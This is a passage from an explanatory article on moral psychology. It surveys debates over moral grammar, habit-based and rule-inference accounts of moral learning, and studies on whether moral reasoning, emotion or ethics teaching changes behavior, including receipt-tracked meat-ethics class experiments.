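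The main objection is that children might learn the principles without anyone teaching them. *Gramática moral universal*, a Brazilian review of the debate, finds the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument unconvincing for morality and says people's answers to trolley problems have simpler explanations. One is Cushman and Young's suggestion that the distinction between means and side effects isn't specifically moral. The review also objects that moral norms vary without limit. In the version of Chomsky's theory that moral grammarians borrow, languages differ only in the settings of a fixed number of switches, and it is hard to see which switches could produce every known rule about food, sex and the dead.

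Dwyer, Huebner and Hauser described two predictions of the theory in *The Linguistic Analogy* (2010). The first, that people's judgments depend on how they analyze an action, has plenty of support, but most rival theories also predict it. The second, that moral judgments come from a dedicated faculty and are largely unaffected by context, is more distinctive but much less plausible. As McHugh and colleagues note, moral judgments change with the order in which people read the cases and with the emotions they feel at the time.

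Critics of moral grammar still have to explain how children could learn principles that nobody states. Two answers come from research on learning, one of them proposed by Cushman, who had helped write the case for moral grammar in 2008.

### Habits and forecasts

In 2013, Cushman's *Action, Outcome, and Value* and the psychologist Molly Crockett's *Models of Morality* independently applied a distinction from research on reinforcement learning, the study of how animals, people and machines learn from reward and punishment. A learner can choose an act based on its habit value, a running record of how well that kind of act has turned out before, or based on a forecast of what the act will lead to this time.

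The rule for updating a habit value is

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here Q is the current value of the act, r is the reward or punishment that has just followed it, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much one experience changes Q. Q rises if the result is better than Q and falls if it is worse.

The forecast value of an act is

Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

The learner multiplies the probability of each possible outcome, given the act, by how good or bad that outcome would be, and adds up the results.

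Suppose a four-year-old boy hits his sister with a stick. She screams, and his father sends him to his room. The scream and the punishment are together worth −10 to him. The habit value of hitting starts at 0 and α is 0.5, so the first punishment moves it to 0 + 0.5 × (−10 − 0) = −5. The second moves it to −5 + 0.5 × (−10 + 5) = −7.5, and the third to −8.75. If he is also certain after the first punishment that hitting will always bring the same result, his forecast value is −10 from then on.

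His parents now replace the stick with a foam sword. They tell him that it can't hurt anyone and that he may hit his sister with it, and she says she wants to play.

| | Habit value | Forecast value |
|---|---|---|
| After the first punishment | −5 | −10 |
| After the second | −7.5 | −10 |
| After the third | −8.75 | −10 |
| After he learns that the sword is harmless | −8.75 | 0 |

The forecast changes at once because he no longer expects harm. The habit value stays at −8.75 because the rule changes it only after he acts and sees what happens. If he swings the sword and nothing bad happens, the value rises to about −4.4, then to about −2.2 after a second harmless swing. But because hitting feels wrong to him, he may avoid trying, and the feeling could then last for years.

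In a 2012 paper, Cushman and colleagues reported that adults also have feelings of this kind. They asked people to perform pretend violent acts, such as firing a fake gun at the experimenter's face. The participants knew nobody would get hurt, but their blood vessels constricted more than those of people who watched someone else do the same things or who made similar movements without the pretend violence. This suggests that people are averse to the act itself, apart from any harm they expect from it.

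The distinction improves on Greene's contrast between emotion and deliberation because both ways of choosing involve caring about something. Habit attaches value to the act, while forecasting attaches it to the outcome. In the footbridge case, a person has seen pushing lead to bad results since childhood but has almost no such experience with pulling levers. Someone who relies on habit will therefore object more to the push, even though they expect either action to result in one death instead of five.

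Habit learning could also explain some moral dumbfounding. When the interviewer tells a student that Julie and Mark came to no harm, the predicted outcome changes, but the act still feels wrong. However, few students could have learned that bad value by committing incest and suffering for it. It would have to come from seeing how others react to the subject, or from some similar act. The equation doesn't specify which acts count as similar, so a theorist who can decide this afterwards can fit almost any result. For example, if the boy regards swinging a foam sword as a new kind of act, its habit value starts at 0 and he plays happily.

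Habit and forecasting don't correspond neatly to intuition and reasoning either, because someone can forecast without noticing it. If the boy does this before he swings, and the forecast makes him feel that the game is all right, his judgment is an intuition by Haidt's definition.

### Learning a rule from its violations

The philosopher Shaun Nichols has a different account of how children learn principles that nobody states. He thinks they infer a rule from examples of people breaking it, and use the statistics of those examples to work out how broad the rule is.

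Suppose a nursery school has a rule about a rug and four wet things: boots, a coat, an umbrella and a bucket. On the narrow reading, children mustn't put any of them on the rug, so there are four ways to break the rule. On the broad reading, they also mustn't leave one there if someone else put it there, so there are eight. A new girl sees the teacher scold three children, each of whom had put something wet on the rug.

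Both readings forbid what the three children did, but the examples are more likely under the narrow one. If every way of breaking the rule is equally likely to come up, a given violation has a probability of 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/8 under the broad one. For three violations, the probabilities are 1/64 and 1/512, so the evidence favors the narrow rule by 8 to 1. If the girl initially thought both readings equally likely, she should now be about 89 percent confident in the narrow one. A single scolding for leaving the umbrella where it was would rule out the narrow reading.

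In this way, a child could learn that doing something is worse than allowing it, without an inborn grammar or hearing anyone state the rule. This is close to the action principle that Cushman and colleagues tested. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols and colleagues (2016) checked transcripts of adults talking to young children and found that nearly all the reprimands concerned something the child had done, rather than something the child had let happen.

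They also gave adults examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule and asked what else the rule forbade. After one example of someone deliberately causing the forbidden result, participants tended to think the rule didn't cover people who merely allowed it. Nichols predicted an effect in this direction, but his arithmetic supports a weaker one, since one violation in the nursery example favors the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. The participants must have expected from the start that rules are about what people do, and a defender of moral grammar could say this expectation is innate.

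In *Moral Empiricism and the Bias for Act-Based Rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) tested whether experience can change people's expectation that a new rule forbids only producing a result, not allowing it. Some participants first learned three rules that forbade allowing a result, and others learned three that forbade only producing it. Everyone then learned a new rule from examples. After those few minutes' experience with other rules, the first group was more likely to think that the new rule also forbade allowing the result. Children could therefore pick up the expectation from the many rules they meet, most of which concern actions. But the study doesn't prove that they do, because evidence might also override an inborn expectation.

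The calculation also assumes that the scoldings are a fair sample of what the rule forbids. In practice, a teacher notices the boy who drops his wet coat on the rug and misses the one who walks past it. A girl who understood this would draw a weaker conclusion. Otherwise, she might grow up too confident that letting bad things happen is acceptable. Nichols's theory mainly explains which rule a child learns and leaves open why she cares about keeping it. Her motive could come from habit learning or from the sympathy that Haidt considers inborn.

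### Educated intuitions

A child who infers a rule in this way is following the evidence, though she may not know it. By the definition Kohlberg and Haidt share, she isn't reasoning. But her intuition is hardly arbitrary, since different evidence would have given her a different one. Several philosophers and psychologists have concluded that intuitions can be educated, so an immediate judgment can still reflect what a person has learned about reasons.

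In *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), whose title plays on Haidt's, Peter Railton argues that feelings belong to a learning system that constantly tracks risks, drawbacks and other people's points of view, and corrects its expectations when they prove wrong. For example, an experienced teacher may sense that a joke has humiliated a pupil before she can explain how she knows. Her feeling is quick because she has seen hundreds of pupils react to jokes, and it would have been different if this pupil had been laughing too. Hanno Sauer gives conscious reasoning a larger role in *Moral Judgments as Educated Intuitions* (2017), arguing that the reasons people discuss, even after they have judged, gradually shape what they later find obvious. In his view, a judgment can remain rational after it becomes automatic.

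McHugh and colleagues think people learn what is wrong by treating acts as wrong while pursuing some other aim. In their example, your colleague Sam starts gossiping about something another colleague told him in confidence. You feel uncomfortable, change the subject, and decide not to tell Sam anything sensitive. You never call the gossip wrong, even to yourself, but you have treated it as wrong, and each similar conversation makes the reaction more automatic.

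People can also acquire a moral intuition by starting with a principle. Suppose a man becomes convinced that it is unfair to talk about people who can't answer back. At first he has to remind himself of this principle in the middle of an enjoyable story. If he keeps applying it in different places and with different friends, he will eventually feel uncomfortable as soon as a story like that starts. McHugh and colleagues expect such a reaction to become as automatic as one learned without thinking. Pizarro and Bloom made a similar point about someone who once thought hard about stem cell research.

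On this view, as Haidt argued, people usually judge without reasoning at the time, and much of their moral learning comes from practice and from other people's reactions. But as rationalists argue, intuitions can also respond to good reasons, and a person's past reasoning can be among their causes. The view leaves open how much of a typical person's moral education involves reasoning, which is much of what Haidt and Kohlberg disagreed about. The man who trained himself out of gossip may be unusual. Haidt could say that most people who dislike gossip grew up among others who disliked it.

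An educated intuition is only as good as the experience that formed it. If a girl's relatives consistently frown when she plays with children of a lower caste and smile when she comes home, by the age of ten she will feel immediately that such friendships are wrong, and she will trust that feeling as much as her dislike of hitting. But she gets no sign of how the other children feel about it, because she never sees them after she leaves. She might find out by becoming friends with one of them, as Haidt would probably recommend, or by asking herself how she would feel in their place, which Kohlberg would count as the beginning of moral reasoning.

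## Do better moral reasoners behave better?

A girl who imagines herself in the other children's place may conclude that avoiding them is unfair, but still avoid them because she is afraid of what her aunts will say. Rationalists expect such gaps between judgment and action to narrow as people reason better. Haidt expects conduct to follow moral emotion more closely than moral reasoning. Researchers have mostly tested these expectations by measuring how closely people's reasoning and feelings correlate with their behavior.

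In the first large study, in the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal with no apparent risk of being caught. In one test, children graded their own papers after the researchers had secretly copied their answers. Children who knew more about right and wrong behaved only slightly better. Honesty in one situation also predicted honesty in another only weakly, with an average correlation of about 0.23 between tests, so a boy who changed his answers in a spelling test might still leave loose coins alone.

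Kohlberg took this as evidence against the "bag of virtues" and thought people's reasoning would predict their conduct better. But the low correlation between the tests also limits how well any measure can predict the result of one test. If a single trait of honesty lay behind all the tests, even a perfect measure of it would correlate with any one test at only about 0.48, the square root of 0.23. Reasoning could therefore affect conduct and still predict single acts rather badly.

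Some early evidence for Kohlberg's view came from Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which an experimenter ordered people to give someone increasingly severe electric shocks. (The victim was an actor and the shocks were fake.) Kohlberg interviewed some of the participants. Seventy-five percent of those he placed at Stage 6 refused or quit, compared with 13 percent of those at Stage 4 or below. However, he was using an early scoring system that was more generous than his later one.

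Two reviews published in 1980 came to different conclusions. In *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action*, Augusto Blasi covered research on delinquency, honesty, altruism, conformity and other conduct. He found that the studies supported a link with moral reasoning overall, but with qualifications in each area. The other review found little evidence that people at the postconventional level behave differently from everyone else, partly because researchers had found so few people at that level. Both reviews could be right, because reasoning could affect behavior at the lower stages, where most people are, even if nobody can tell whether it does at the postconventional level.

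Blasi also warned that intelligence might explain the link between moral reasoning and conduct. Haidt emphasized this in 2001, pointing out that intelligent people score higher on Kohlberg's interview and also tend to cheat less. In the few studies that had controlled for intelligence, the link often disappeared.

### Delinquency and reoffending

Later evidence on delinquents partly answers this objection. A 2006 meta-analysis of 50 studies found that juvenile delinquents scored 0.76 standard deviations lower on moral judgment than other people their age. If scores follow a bell curve, the average nondelinquent scored higher than about 78 percent of the delinquents. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for intelligence, age, gender and social class.

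But the difference was especially large for delinquents in custody and in studies where the scorers knew who was delinquent. Scorers who know that a boy has been in trouble may read his answers less generously. Custody could also lower a boy's score, because Stage 1 and Stage 2 reasoning may be sensible in a place where guards give the orders and inmates trade favors.

Hammond Tarry and Nicholas Emler found no link between moral reasoning and behavior in a study of 789 boys aged 12 to 15, described in *Teenagers’ delinquency is associated with their attitudes to authority* (Jarrett, 2007). Boys with a low opinion of teachers and the police reported more stealing and fighting. Behavior was also related to the boys' values, such as keeping promises and telling the truth. Caring about keeping promises seems to have mattered more than being able to explain why people should keep them. However,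 the boys reported their own offenses, and a boy who likes to appear tough might exaggerate both his crimes and his contempt for the police.

*Moral development and recidivism* (2011) combined 19 studies of 15,992 offenders and found that those with more mature moral development reoffended less. The correlation was stronger for moral cognition (0.20) than for moral emotion (0.11).

If 200 offenders, half of whom will reoffend, were divided into two equal groups by how well they reason about moral problems, a correlation of 0.20 would mean that about 40 of the 100 better reasoners reoffend, compared with 60 of the 100 worse ones. That difference is worth knowing about, but using it to predict whether a particular offender will reoffend would give the wrong answer 40 percent of the time. Dividing the same people by moral emotion would give groups with about 45 and 55 reoffenders.

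This runs against Haidt's claim about conduct. He could reply that emotion is harder to measure, since offenders can easily say they feel sorry. Evidence from outside the justice system doesn't clearly favor either side. Malti and Krettenauer (2013), in *The relation of moral emotion attributions to prosocial and antisocial behavior*, combined 42 studies of how children and adolescents expect to feel after doing right or wrong, and found a correlation of 0.18 between those expected feelings and their behavior. Shang and Su (2020), in a Chinese meta-analysis, found that helpful behavior correlated moderately with both moral cognition and moral emotion. Emotion correlated more strongly than cognition only in adolescence.

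The correlation with reoffending also varied with the source of the data, from 0.32 when offenders reported their own later crimes to only 0.09 in official records. Official records miss crimes that the police never hear about, which would make a real link look weaker. But offenders who know how to give mature answers in an interview may also know not to admit to later crimes, which would make a link appear where none exists.

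Even a reliable correlation between moral reasoning and behavior wouldn't show that better reasoning prevents delinquency. Heynen, Hoogsteder and colleagues (2023) found in *Effectiveness of moral developmental interventions for youth engaged in delinquent behavior* that programs for young offenders improved their moral judgment by 0.39 of a standard deviation. But Heynen, van Vugt and colleagues (2022) found in *De effectiviteit van morele gedragsinterventies bij jeugdige delinquenten* that moral interventions had no effect on reoffending.

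### Psychopaths

Haidt's best case for the importance of emotion is psychopathy. Psychopaths feel little guilt or sympathy, but they can be intelligent and can usually state the rules. If they know that hurting people is wrong and do it anyway, then knowing the good is not enough to make someone choose it, contrary to the Platonic tradition behind Kohlberg.

In 1995, James Blair tested whether psychopaths have this knowledge by giving Turiel's questions about moral rules and conventions to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. The psychopaths largely failed to distinguish the two kinds of rule, and mentioned the victim's welfare less often than the other offenders when they explained their answers. They tended to say that breaking a convention would be wrong even if the authorities allowed it, whereas Blair had expected them to treat hitting someone as only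 a breach of convention. He suggested that they were trying to show that they had learned the rules, perhaps because they hoped to be released.

Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) changed the test so that prisoners could no longer do well by condemning everything. They told 109 prisoners that only some of the acts on a list were morally wrong and asked them to pick out which. Prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict their performance, but intelligence and some components of psychopathy did.

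This is better evidence than Blair's, and it suggests that psychopaths can tell moral rules from conventions. But a prisoner can sort the acts correctly just by knowing what other people think. A rationalist could say that he has learned which acts people call wrong without understanding why they are wrong. Psychopaths may also reason less well than Haidt's argument requires. The 2006 meta-analysis found particularly large delays in moral judgment among delinquents with psychopathic disorder, so a lack of feeling is not the only possible explanation for their conduct.

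### Between judging and acting

To explain why ordinary people fail to do what they think is right, Rest divided moral action into four parts. A person has to notice that a situation raises a moral issue, judge what is right, want to do it more than she wants other things, and carry it out. Trevino (1992) notes that Kohlberg's theory deals mainly with the second part, judgment.

Suppose Nora, who runs a firm's payroll, sees late on a Friday that a temporary worker's pay is £60 short. She has to realize that he may need the money before Monday, judge that she ought to correct the payment now, want that more than she wants to catch her train, and get through an online form that keeps timing out. If she has an 80 percent chance of managing each step once she has managed those before it, she has about a 41 percent chance of correcting the payment (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If she always judged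 correctly, that chance would rise to only 51 percent. Reasoning could therefore be a cause of good conduct and still have a fairly small effect.

Nora might also think that someone should correct the payment, but that it isn't up to her. Kohlberg and Daniel Candee (1984) distinguished judging that an act is right from judging that one is responsible for doing it, and argued that people at higher stages more often make the second judgment. Someone in Milgram's experiment could think the shocks were wrong but hold the experimenter responsible for them. This explanation is still rationalist, because people who reason better take more responsibility. But people can easily change their judgments of responsibility to suit what they want. If Nora wants to catch her train, she may find it obvious that payroll errors are her manager's problem, and Haidt would say she found this reason after she decided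 to leave.

Psychologists call one version of this moral disengagement. Luo and Bussey explain in *Moral disengagement in youth* that it lets people act against their own moral standards without remorse. A boy might tell himself that the child he hit had asked for it. In a meta-analysis of 41 studies, moral disengagement correlated with aggression at 0.35, which is higher than the correlation between moral cognition and reoffending. Being good at finding reasons may not improve people's behavior much if they use the skill to excuse themselves.

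According to *Moral Development, Self, and Identity*, Blasi argued in the early 1980s that people act on their moral judgments only if being moral is a vital part of how they see themselves. On this account, Nora would miss her train because she couldn't think of herself as someone who leaves a worker short of money.

Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, tested this idea by combining 111 studies. Most measured moral identity by showing people a list of traits, such as caring, fair and honest, and asking how much they wanted to have them. Moral identity correlated with moral behavior at 0.22. The correlation was 0.25 in studies that relied entirely on self-reports and 0.21 when researchers observed the behavior or asked someone else about it, so flattering self-descriptions explain little of the result.

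Hertz and Krettenauer concluded that moral identity predicts moral behavior no better than other psychological measures do, although *Moral Cognition in Adolescence and Emerging Adulthood*, by Lapsley, LaPorte and Kelley, cites their meta-analysis as evidence that it is a strong predictor. Their correlation of 0.22 is about average for research in social psychology and almost the same as the 0.23 that Hartshorne and May found between one test of honesty and another. None of the predictors studied so far, whether reasoning, emotion or identity, predicts conduct much better than a single past act does.

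### Ethics professors

If reasoning well about morality makes people behave better, professional ethicists should behave better too. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust have spent years testing this. For *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), they surveyed professors in five American states about their moral views and then about their own behavior. They received answers from 198 ethicists, 208 philosophers in other fields and 167 professors in other departments. They also sent professors emails that appeared to come from students and counted the replies.

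| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought regularly eating the meat of mammals was bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate such meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Did not think the typical professor should give to charity | 9% | 24% | 25% |
| Said they gave at least 3 percent of their income | 66% | 42% | 63% |
| Replied to the emails | 62% | 59% | 58% |

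The figures on meat don't prove that ethicists are hypocrites, because 63 percent of them had eaten no mammal at their last evening meal, and that group could include everyone who disapproved of eating meat. The comparison with professors outside philosophy is more informative. Ethicists were 41 percentage points more likely to disapprove of eating meat but only 8 points less likely to have eaten it, a difference that could be due to chance. Philosophers in other fields disapproved less than ethicists did but had eaten slightly less meat.

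More ethicists than other professors said that they never ate meat, but Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, doubt these answers. Professors' estimates of how many meals with meat they ate per week were too low to match what they said about their last evening meal. Professors also overstated how often they answered students' emails. According to BioEdge, those who claimed to answer at least 98 percent answered about 64 percent of the emails the researchers sent.

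Library records gave the result least favorable to ethicists. Schwitzgebel checked leading British and American libraries for fairly obscure philosophy books, which mostly specialists would borrow. Of the books off the shelf, 8.5 percent of those on ethics were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7 percent of the others. Nobody knows who had these books, and students may have had some of them. Schwitzgebel and Rust have also used so many measures that one difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

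*The Behavior of Ethicists* (2014) pooled 17 measures, including whether people voted, paid conference fees, kept in touch with their mothers and shut the door quietly during a talk. Ethicists fell short in 20.8 percent of the observations and other philosophers in 21.1 percent. Ethicists were also no more consistent. The overall correlation between what people thought right and what they did was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for other professors.

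Haidt cites these studies as support for his view, and they fit his claim about conduct, but they fit his claim about judgment less well. If ethicists used arguments only to justify what they already did, we would expect those who ate as much meat as their colleagues to approve of it as much. Instead, many of them think eating meat is morally bad, though they eat it themselves. Arguments about animals probably changed what they think, even if the effect on what they eat was small.

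Rust and Schwitzgebel discuss several ways reasoning could affect conduct without making ethicists behave better on average. Ethicists may improve only on the particular questions they study. At philosophy conferences, for example, audiences at sessions on environmental ethics left less trash behind, although this result comes from only 67 people. Ethicists might also have started out with weaker moral feelings than other people and used reasoning to catch up. Or reasoning may do harm about as often as good. For example, a professor might conclude one week that she ought to vote and the next week that keeping a library book hurts nobody.

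These possibilities are hard to rule out because the comparison groups also consist of professors. A historian who has never taught ethics still has many years of education and has probably thought about whether to give to charity. The studies therefore test whether people who do a great deal of moral reasoning behave better than people who do an ordinary amount, and they can't show how someone who did none would behave.

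Bioethics Today's *Are ethicists more or less ethical* describes a replication in German-speaking countries by two graduate students, Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner. They surveyed 417 professors and again found that ethicists behaved no better than others on nearly every issue. The exception was meat, which ethicists condemned more and reported eating less. Thirty percent of the ethicists said they ate no meat from mammals, close to the 27 percent in the American survey. The two surveys differed more from each other than ethicists differed from their colleagues in either one, so a professor's surroundings seem to affect her diet more than her specialty does.

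The result on meat fits the idea that ethicists' behavior improves on the questions they study. Philosophers have argued about eating animals for decades, and someone who is convinced can act on it at the next meal, which is much easier than becoming a kinder person. But the professors chose their fields, and some may have taken up ethics because they already felt bad about eating animals. A survey can't separate them from those the arguments persuaded.

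## Does teaching people moral reasons change what they do?

Experiments are better than surveys for finding out whether moral reasons change conduct. Researchers give the reasons to some people and not to others, then record what both groups do. They have done this mostly with students, but people first hear moral reasons much earlier, usually from a parent just after doing something wrong.

### Explaining and punishing at home

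Suppose a five-year-old girl knocks down a tower her brother built. Her father can send her to her room, or he can point out that her brother is crying because she wrecked his work. The psychologist Martin Hoffman called the first response power assertion and the second induction.

Hoffman thought induction, in which a parent explains how a child's behavior hurt someone, works by joining a reason to empathy. A girl who has wrecked something of her brother's probably feels some distress when he cries, but she may not connect it with what she did. When her father makes the connection, her distress becomes guilt. If he only threatens her, she thinks about what will happen to her instead. Hoffman accepted that a parent has to apply some pressure to make a child listen, but thought too much would leave her too frightened or angry to take in the explanation. After hundreds of such episodes, she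 remembers that wrecking people's things hurts them but forgets who told her, and the idea comes to feel like her own. Kohlberg and Haidt could both accept most of this, since the father gives a reason, but it would have little effect on a child who felt nothing when her brother cried.

In 1996, Julia Krevans and John Gibbs reported that young adolescents whose parents used more induction were more empathic and more helpful, and that differences in empathy could account for the link with helpfulness. But children also influence their parents, since a child who listens is easier to reason with. Daniel Choe, Sheryl Olson and Arnold Sameroff (2013) followed 241 children from age 3 to age 10 and found influence in both directions. Mothers who reasoned more with their three-year-olds had children with fewer behavior problems at five and a half, but three-year-olds whose teachers reported more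 behavior problems later received more physical punishment. Even a study like this can't rule out a common cause, such as a calm temperament that a mother passes on to her child and that also makes her more inclined to explain.

An experiment by Ross Parke (1969) avoids these problems, though it covers minutes instead of years. Young boys heard a loud buzzer when they reached for certain toys, and Parke later left them alone with the toys. Some boys had also heard a reason not to touch them: the experimenter had no other toys like these and couldn't use them again if they broke. These boys touched the toys less. So a reason can affect what a child does when nobody is watching, at least for a short time and when the child has little to lose by obeying.

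### From discussing dilemmas to making rules

Kohlberg's student Moshe Blatt tried to teach moral reasoning in a classroom. He met a group of sixth graders once a week for 12 weeks, let them argue about dilemmas, and then supported arguments about one stage above the ones most of them used. According to Crain, more than half moved up a full stage. Later attempts, some of them longer, usually produced gains of a third of a stage or less.

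In *Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?* (1985), André Schlaefli, James Rest and Stephen Thoma combined 55 studies of moral education that all used Rest's Defining Issues Test. Dilemma discussions raised scores by about 0.41 of a standard deviation, enough to move an average student past roughly 66 percent of an untaught group. Programs meant to promote general psychological development raised them by 0.36. Humanities and social studies courses raised them by only 0.09, and programs shorter than three weeks did no better.

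The test measures how people rate moral considerations, so these gains don't show that anyone behaved differently. Students might also have learned which considerations teachers take seriously. Heynen and colleagues reviewed programs for young offenders. The programs improved moral judgment by almost the same amount as the dilemma discussions, but moral interventions had no effect on reoffending.

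By 1985, Kohlberg himself had moved on from discussing hypothetical dilemmas, partly because he found that none of the teachers who had successfully led such discussions in one project were still doing so a year later. He also came to think that the discussions left out too much of school life. Students might spend an hour on whether Heinz should steal, then return to a school where students stole from one another and nobody thought it was their business. In *Moral Education Reappraised* (1978), he departed considerably from his earlier mockery of the "bag of virtues" and wrote that a moral educator has to deal with behavior as well as reasoning, and with what students value as well as how they argue for it.

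Students in the Just Community schools discussed problems of their own and had to live with their decisions. At the Cluster School in Cambridge, Massachusetts, someone stole nine dollars from a student's purse. At a meeting, one girl argued that everyone was to blame because people didn't care enough about the community. The students agreed that if the thief didn't come forward, each of them would pay fifteen cents to replace the money. According to Kohlberg, the stealing stopped.

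A student at that meeting heard an argument, saw that her friends minded about theft, and learned that the next theft would cost her money. Any of these could have kept her from stealing. Students had also chosen to attend the school, so they may have been unusually willing to cooperate. Kohlberg had good reasons for changing so many things at once, but doing so made his schools poor evidence about the effect of moral arguments.

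### Meat on campus

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer tested a much smaller intervention and measured conduct much better in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020). Singer, who is well known for his arguments against eating meat, and Cokelet expected students who studied those arguments to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because he had found little evidence that ethics professors behave better than other professors.

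The researchers divided 1,332 students in four introductory courses at the University of California, Riverside, between two topics. One group read an article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that our enjoyment of meat doesn't justify the suffering factory farming causes. These students discussed the article for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant and received a link to an optional 11-minute film with footage from factory farms. The other group read and discussed an article by Singer about giving to charity, also with an optional film. The researchers then obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students, who didn't know anyone was tracking their purchases.

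In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) repeated the experiment with 730 students. This time every student in the courses studied meat ethics, and the researchers compared them with students outside the courses. About half the discussion groups began with the film, and the others didn't see it. The table shows how many purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat. The researchers chose this cutoff to exclude most snacks.

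| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2020: studied charity | 52% | 52% |
| 2020: studied meat | 52% | 45% |
| 2023: outside the courses | 52% | 53% |
| 2023: studied meat, all students | 51% | 42% |
| 2023: studied meat, with film | 51% | 37% |
| 2023: studied meat, without film | 50% | 47% |

Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Yep, It Replicates!*, admitted he had been nervous that the first result was a fluke. Many students seem to have cut down a little on meat, but hardly anyone became a vegetarian. In the first study, the researchers looked closely at 38 students who bought little meat after the class and found only one who had clearly given it up since.

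The receipts are strong evidence because they don't rely on students reporting their own behavior, but other parts of the experiments are less convincing. In the first study, students also received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant. Only a third of them used it, and in both groups 10 percent of those who did bought something without meat. Schwitzgebel and colleagues point out that an effect was hard to detect with so few vouchers used. But the margin of error was about six percentage points either way, so an effect as large as the one in the receipts is unlikely. Perhaps students see a free meal as a chance to eat meat.

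In the second study, the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the 730 students. At the end of class, those students were also invited to make an anonymous pledge not to eat factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, but the comparison group was not. About 39 percent of the class pledged. The pledge may therefore explain some of the fall in meat purchases, though the first study found a fall without one.

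Singer's article on charity was less successful. Students who read it were slightly less likely than the others to say they would avoid spending a lot on luxuries. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the students may have reacted against the argument or seen more clearly what they would have to give up. Meat may be an unusually favorable case, because a student can act on the argument by ordering something else at lunch.

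### How long does the change last?

In the first Riverside study, the effect showed no sign of fading over several weeks. But the researchers had few receipts from late December, so they could have missed a gradual return to old habits.

A German experiment found a much shorter effect. In *Essays in Behavioral and Experimental Economics*, Epperson (2021) reports that he and Andreas Gerster offered 330 students a choice between two five-minute virtual-reality films. One showed the life of pigs on intensive farms, narrated from a pig's point of view. The other was a tour of the German central bank that the students had seen a few minutes earlier. About 30 percent preferred to watch the bank tour again, even when the pig film was free.

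The researchers offered each student various payments for watching one film or the other, then drew one of the offers at random. Chance therefore partly determined who saw the pig film, so the researchers could compare students who were equally keen to see it. Watching the pig film reduced the share of canteen meals with meat by 6 to 9 percentage points, but after about a week the effect was indistinguishable from zero. A later paper from the project, *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior* (2026), reports that people who preferred to avoid the film were especially responsive to it, but that their response vanished within two weeks.

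The longest follow-up comes from Occidental College in California, where Andrew Jalil and colleagues gave some economics classes a 50-minute talk on meat and others a talk on a different subject. Accounts conflict on how long the effect lasted. Schwitzgebel and colleagues wrote that the students' meat purchases fell from about 58 to 54 percent and slowly returned to roughly their old level by the end of the year. In their own summary in the University of Oxford's *Abstracts*, Jalil and colleagues wrote that the effect was stronger in the first semester but remained statistically significant over the full academic year.

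The follow-up, *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years* (Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante, 2023), found that the effect did not fade. Relative to the change in the control group, meat purchases among students who heard the talk were down 4.6 percentage points in the first year, 6.4 in the second and 9.7 in the third. Some of the growth in the effect is misleading, because final-year students seem not to have responded to the talk, so the average reduction rose when they graduated. Among students who stayed for all three years, the reductions were 7.5, 7.9 and 9.7 points.

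Such a lasting effect from a single talk is surprising, and the study is small for such a conclusion. The researchers assigned whole classes, and there were only ten, so friendships or a vegetarian trend in one or two classes could have affected the result. The talk also gave students more than moral reasons. It spent about 25 minutes on climate change and 20 on the health benefits of eating less meat, and students received a list of plant-based meals in the college dining halls. A student who ate less meat only for health reasons would still count as a success.

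Two other studies show how much the measure of success matters. *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities* (Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues, 2025) reports both. In Edinburgh, people watched a film of about 40 minutes and then received a café voucher. Of those who saw a film about farming and the environment, 73 percent chose a meal without meat, compared with 29 percent of those who saw a film about renewable energy. But the final sample had only 39 people, and the researchers recorded one meal each. At Cambridge, about 20 percent of students who saw a film on the environmental or ethical problems with animal farming chose a plant-based dinner, while none of the 20 students in the control group did. The researchers assigned the films by college and didn't ask about diets beforehand, so the colleges may have differed from the start. The organization that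 made the films about animal farming also paid for the research.

Rethink Priorities' *Effectiveness of a theory informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* describes a stricter test. Americans watched either a 20-minute documentary about the harms of eating meat or a motivational speech. Twelve days later, they took a survey that appeared unrelated, so they had less reason to say what the researchers might want to hear. Even very large changes in what people intended to eat did not change what they ate.

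### Argument, emotion or example?

The Riverside students heard an argument, but they also learned upsetting facts and spent an hour with people who took vegetarianism seriously. Schwitzgebel and colleagues accept that any of these could explain why the students bought less meat. A single class probably didn't improve their moral reasoning in general, since programs shorter than three weeks barely did so in the 1985 review. They more likely responded to something specific about meat.

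The second study gives some evidence that the film didn't cause the whole effect. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 35 to 51 percent in the groups that saw the film, and from 37 to 56 percent in those that didn't. When the researchers counted purchases of any size, the share with meat fell by about nine percentage points with the film and five without it, a gap that could easily be due to chance. For larger purchases, the fall without the film was too small to distinguish from no change. Leaving out the film doesn't remove emotion, however, because Rachels' article also describes how the animals suffer.

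The teaching assistants' own diets didn't seem to matter much either. In the first study, everyone who taught the meat classes was a vegetarian. In the second, most weren't, and their students' meat purchases fell from 28 to 23 percent, while those of vegetarians' students fell from 30 to 23 percent. Classmates may have had more influence. The share of students who took the pledge varied from 5 percent in one discussion group to 79 percent in another. One assistant reported that a student stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

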